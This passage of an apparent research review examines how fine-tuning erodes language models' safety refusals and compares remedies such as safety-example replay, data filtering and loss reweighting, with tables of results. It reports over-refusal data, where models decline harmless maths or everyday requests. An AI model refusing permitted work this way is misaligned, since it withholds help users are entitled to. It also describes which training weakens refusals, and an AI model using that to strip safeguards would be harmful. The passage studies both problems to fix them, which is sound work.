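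Training on mathematics damaged safety the most in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, although Cao and colleagues found that it rarely weakened refusals. Cao's team tested released chat models, while Alssum's started from a model with a single round of safety fine-tuning. Models with less safety training may therefore need replay more.

Replay also worked when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. In the mathematics task, ordinary fine-tuning on this data made 76.7 percent of answers unsafe. Replay with stored outputs cut this to 2.3 percent with 250 safety examples, and to 3.5 percent with only 50.

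### Which safety examples to add

Safety datasets contain more than refusals. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used an automatic classifier to sort a pool of 2,483 safety examples into four types:

| Instruction | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Declining to outline how to steal from a shop |
| Harmful | Safe answer | Discussing contested religious customs with care |
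| Harmless | Refusal | Answering a question about robbery laws with a warning that robbery is a crime |
| Harmless | Answer | Agreeing to show how to cook something |

In one study, researchers added 50 examples of a single type to 20,000 ordinary instructions, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture, and repeated this for each type. Over ten random draws, examples of refusing harmful instructions reduced harmful answers the most, and the model stayed equally helpful.

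The researchers then chose refusals from across the categories of harm. One method randomly picked the same number from each category. Another picked the refusals most similar to labeled examples of each category from a different dataset. The table gives the average harmfulness of the model's answers, from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The random examples in the first column could be of any type.

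| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals, equal numbers per category | Refusals, most similar to each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The paper's main result is a 41 percent reduction in harmfulness, which matches the fall from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples. Its abstract gives the extra data as 0.05 percent, but 100 examples are 0.5 percent of 20,000. The reduction may also be partly due to chance, since the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples. With 100 examples drawn equally from each category, the reduction was 33 percent.

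Selecting examples carefully helps most when only a few can be used, but the number of examples matters more. A random set of 250 did better than any selection of 150 or fewer, and with 1,000 examples the selection method made little difference.

Taking equal numbers of examples from each category upsamples the categories that have few. Pham and colleagues report averages over all categories, though, so their results do not show whether the categories with few examples gained most.

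Despite the paper's title, the main experiment provides more evidence about learning than about forgetting, because the Llama 2 model was apparently the pretrained version, which had no safety training to forget. The researchers also tested two models already trained as assistants, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. With 100 examples, choosing equal numbers from each category instead of selecting at random lowered harmfulness from 0.83 to 0.70 in Llama 3 and from 1.09 to 0.97 in Qwen 2.5.

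Models also seem to need more examples to learn refusals than to keep them. Fifty examples barely improved the pretrained model, while in Alssum and colleagues' study, replaying 50 examples kept an already safe model's rate of unsafe answers at 3.5 percent. The two studies used different methods and tests, so the comparison is rough.

### Predicting what a model will forget

A developer could also replay the examples that the model is most likely to forget during the new training. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo models on one new task at a time and measured how much each task raised the loss on as many as 140,000 earlier training examples. They arranged the results in a grid with a row for each task and a column for each example.

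Multiplying a fragility score for each example by a destructiveness score for each task explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. So the models tended to forget many of the same examples whatever they learned next. Adding two more pairs of scores raised the explained share to at least 69 percent. Forgetting followed more complicated patterns in more capable models.

Similarity in wording, internal representations or gradients barely predicted which examples a model forgot, with all three correlations below 0.1. Overlap determines forgetting in the two-weight model, but developers evidently cannot measure it in a real model with these simple comparisons.

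To predict the damage from a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on just 30 examples and filled in the rest of the row from tasks with similar effects, much as a shop recommends products from other customers' purchases. They then replayed a batch of old examples every 8 or 32 steps, choosing each example with a probability proportional to

exp(predicted forgetting / temperature)

where a lower temperature concentrates replay on the most fragile examples. In most setups this reduced forgetting on other earlier data significantly more than random replay did. It brought no significant gain on separate tests of ability, and the researchers did not study safety. The more accurate version also needs an extra fine-tuning run to measure the initial 30 examples.

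### Changing the new data instead

Replay requires the old safety examples, which customers usually don't have. Bach and colleagues instead filter the customer's own data. They discard examples with unusually high or low loss, then keep the 20% of each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

In one experiment, models were trained on four ordinary tasks in a row, and the results were averaged over the four stages. Filtering the training examples lowered the rate at which harmful requests succeeded from 36.7 to 10.2 percent in Qwen 2.5 and from 44.2 to 18.3 percent in Llama 3.1, with no loss of average task performance in Qwen and almost none in Llama. Part of the gain came from training on less data, since training on a random fifth of the examples lowered the rates to 31.1 and 31.9 percent. Limiting the size of every gradient helped Qwen little, so the choice of examples seems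 to matter as well as the size of the steps. The filter adds 51 percent to the computation and cannot teach a refusal that the model never learned.

Another option is to keep all the new data but change how much each part counts. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, apply inverse-frequency weighting to the tokens in the new examples. In worked solutions to mathematics problems, the final answers make up only about 5 percent of the tokens, so ordinary fine-tuning spends about 95 percent of its loss budget on the explanation. Their method gives each token in a group of n tokens a multiplier proportional to

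n^(α − 1)

When α is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. When α is 0, the answers and the explanations each get half of the budget, which multiplies the weight on each answer token by 9.8. When α is below 0, the smaller group gets more than half.

They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on such problems, using five random seeds:

| α | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics accuracy |
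|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 7.8% | 67.8% |
| 0 | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4% |
| −0.5 | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8% |

Equal budgets prevented about a third of the loss of refusals, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The gain appeared with all five seeds. Going beyond equal budgets preserved more refusals but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

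A likely reason is that the explanations are long prose replies, so they affect how the model answers users more than a bare number does. This would fit Cao and colleagues' finding that the format of new data matters more than its subject. It also limits the method. Heimann and Jacob note that in general instruction data, which damage refusals most, the useful content makes up most of each reply, so equal budgets would put more weight on the boilerplate.

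### Overfitting and unnecessary refusals

Upsampling a handful of texts can lead a model to memorize them instead of learning the behavior, and too many passes can undo early gains, as in the 100-pass experiment by Mousavi and colleagues. A developer with few refusals can vary how the refusals are worded, which Huang and colleagues found makes safe behavior last longer. A language model can generate this text cheaply; Pham and colleagues used one to write refusals to about 3,000 harmful requests for roughly 70 cents.

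Repeated text also takes up training time and capacity. Gu and colleagues found that facts compete for a small model's capacity, so heavily upsampling one kind of example could leave too little capacity for another.

With safety data, the most visible drawback is over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose as they added safety examples. In tests with partly harmful customer data, Alssum and colleagues found that replay with stored outputs raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.3 to 14.4 percent after mathematics training. Penalizing changes to internal signals, which uses no safety examples, raised them only to 3.0 percent.

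*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the ordinary task of making a video, and a model can learn to refuse both. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. A Llama 3 model with its refusals removed declined 3.6 percent of these harmless versions before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

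Adding harmless examples to the training data helps, but they have to resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with just 248 of the rewritten requests:

| Result in Llama 3 | Before safety training | With general instructions | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
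| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A model that refuses nearly every mathematics problem is an extreme case, and the researchers detected refusals only by keywords. Still, using the matched requests worked far better with about a ninetieth of the data. But over-refusal stayed above its starting level, and the model answered harmful requests more often.

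If a developer upsamples refusals from long tasks, like the one at step forty, without adding harmless long tasks, the model may learn to stop whenever it finds an instruction in a file. Pairing each refusal with a harmless version of the same task would reduce that risk. It would also teach the model to rely on the instruction's content instead of the setting, which should help the refusal survive later training on harmless tasks.

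### Dividing a small replay budget

Suppose a customer fine-tunes on 20,000 examples and the developer can add 1,000 safety examples, or about 5 percent. If the developer's full safety dataset has 100,000 examples, 300 of them from long tasks, a random selection of 1,000 will include about three from long tasks. Dividing the 1,000 equally among 20 settings gives long tasks 50 examples, enough for 25 refusals and 25 matched harmless tasks. The other settings lose some examples, but this probably does less harm to common refusals because they usually have larger margins.

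No experiment has tested such a division on rare and common refusals separately. The table compares the remedies by the problem each one addresses.

| Remedy | Problem addressed | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | Late learning, and loss if it leaves a larger margin | Repeated insertion raised the forgetting baseline by about a point (Tirumala and colleagues) | Overfitting to a few texts |
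| Reweighting | Late learning | Extra weight on rare classes sped up plain gradient descent (Kunstner and colleagues) | Unstable steps, and an effect that fades once the model fits its data |
| Equal numbers per category | Mainly late learning | 33% less harmfulness with 100 examples (Pham and colleagues) | Labeling the examples |
| Replay with stored outputs | Early loss | Unsafe answers after mathematics training fell from 66.0% to 0.5% (Alssum and colleagues) | Over-refusal and slightly lower task scores |
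| Scheduled replay | Early loss | Old knowledge kept at 49.0%, against 25.2% with random replay (Atreya and colleagues) | Sensitive settings |
| Replay guided by predicted forgetting | Early loss | Less forgetting than with random replay (Jin and Ren) | An extra fine-tuning run for the more accurate version |
| Leaving out high-gradient examples | Early loss | Successful harmful requests fell from 36.7% to 10.2% (Bach and colleagues) | 51% more computation |
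| Balancing the new task's loss budget | Early loss | About a third of the lost refusals kept at equal accuracy (Heimann and Jacob) | Unsuitable when the answer is most of the reply |
| Matched harmless requests | Over-refusal | Refusals of everyday requests at 21.1%, against 57.2% with general instructions (Xue and colleagues) | More harmful requests answered |
| Earlier placement | Early loss | Better retention after unrelated fine-tuning (Feng and colleagues) | New pretraining runs |
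| Explanations of safe conduct | Late learning | Misconduct fell to about 3%, against 15% with bare demonstrations (Kutasov and colleagues) | Writing good explanations |
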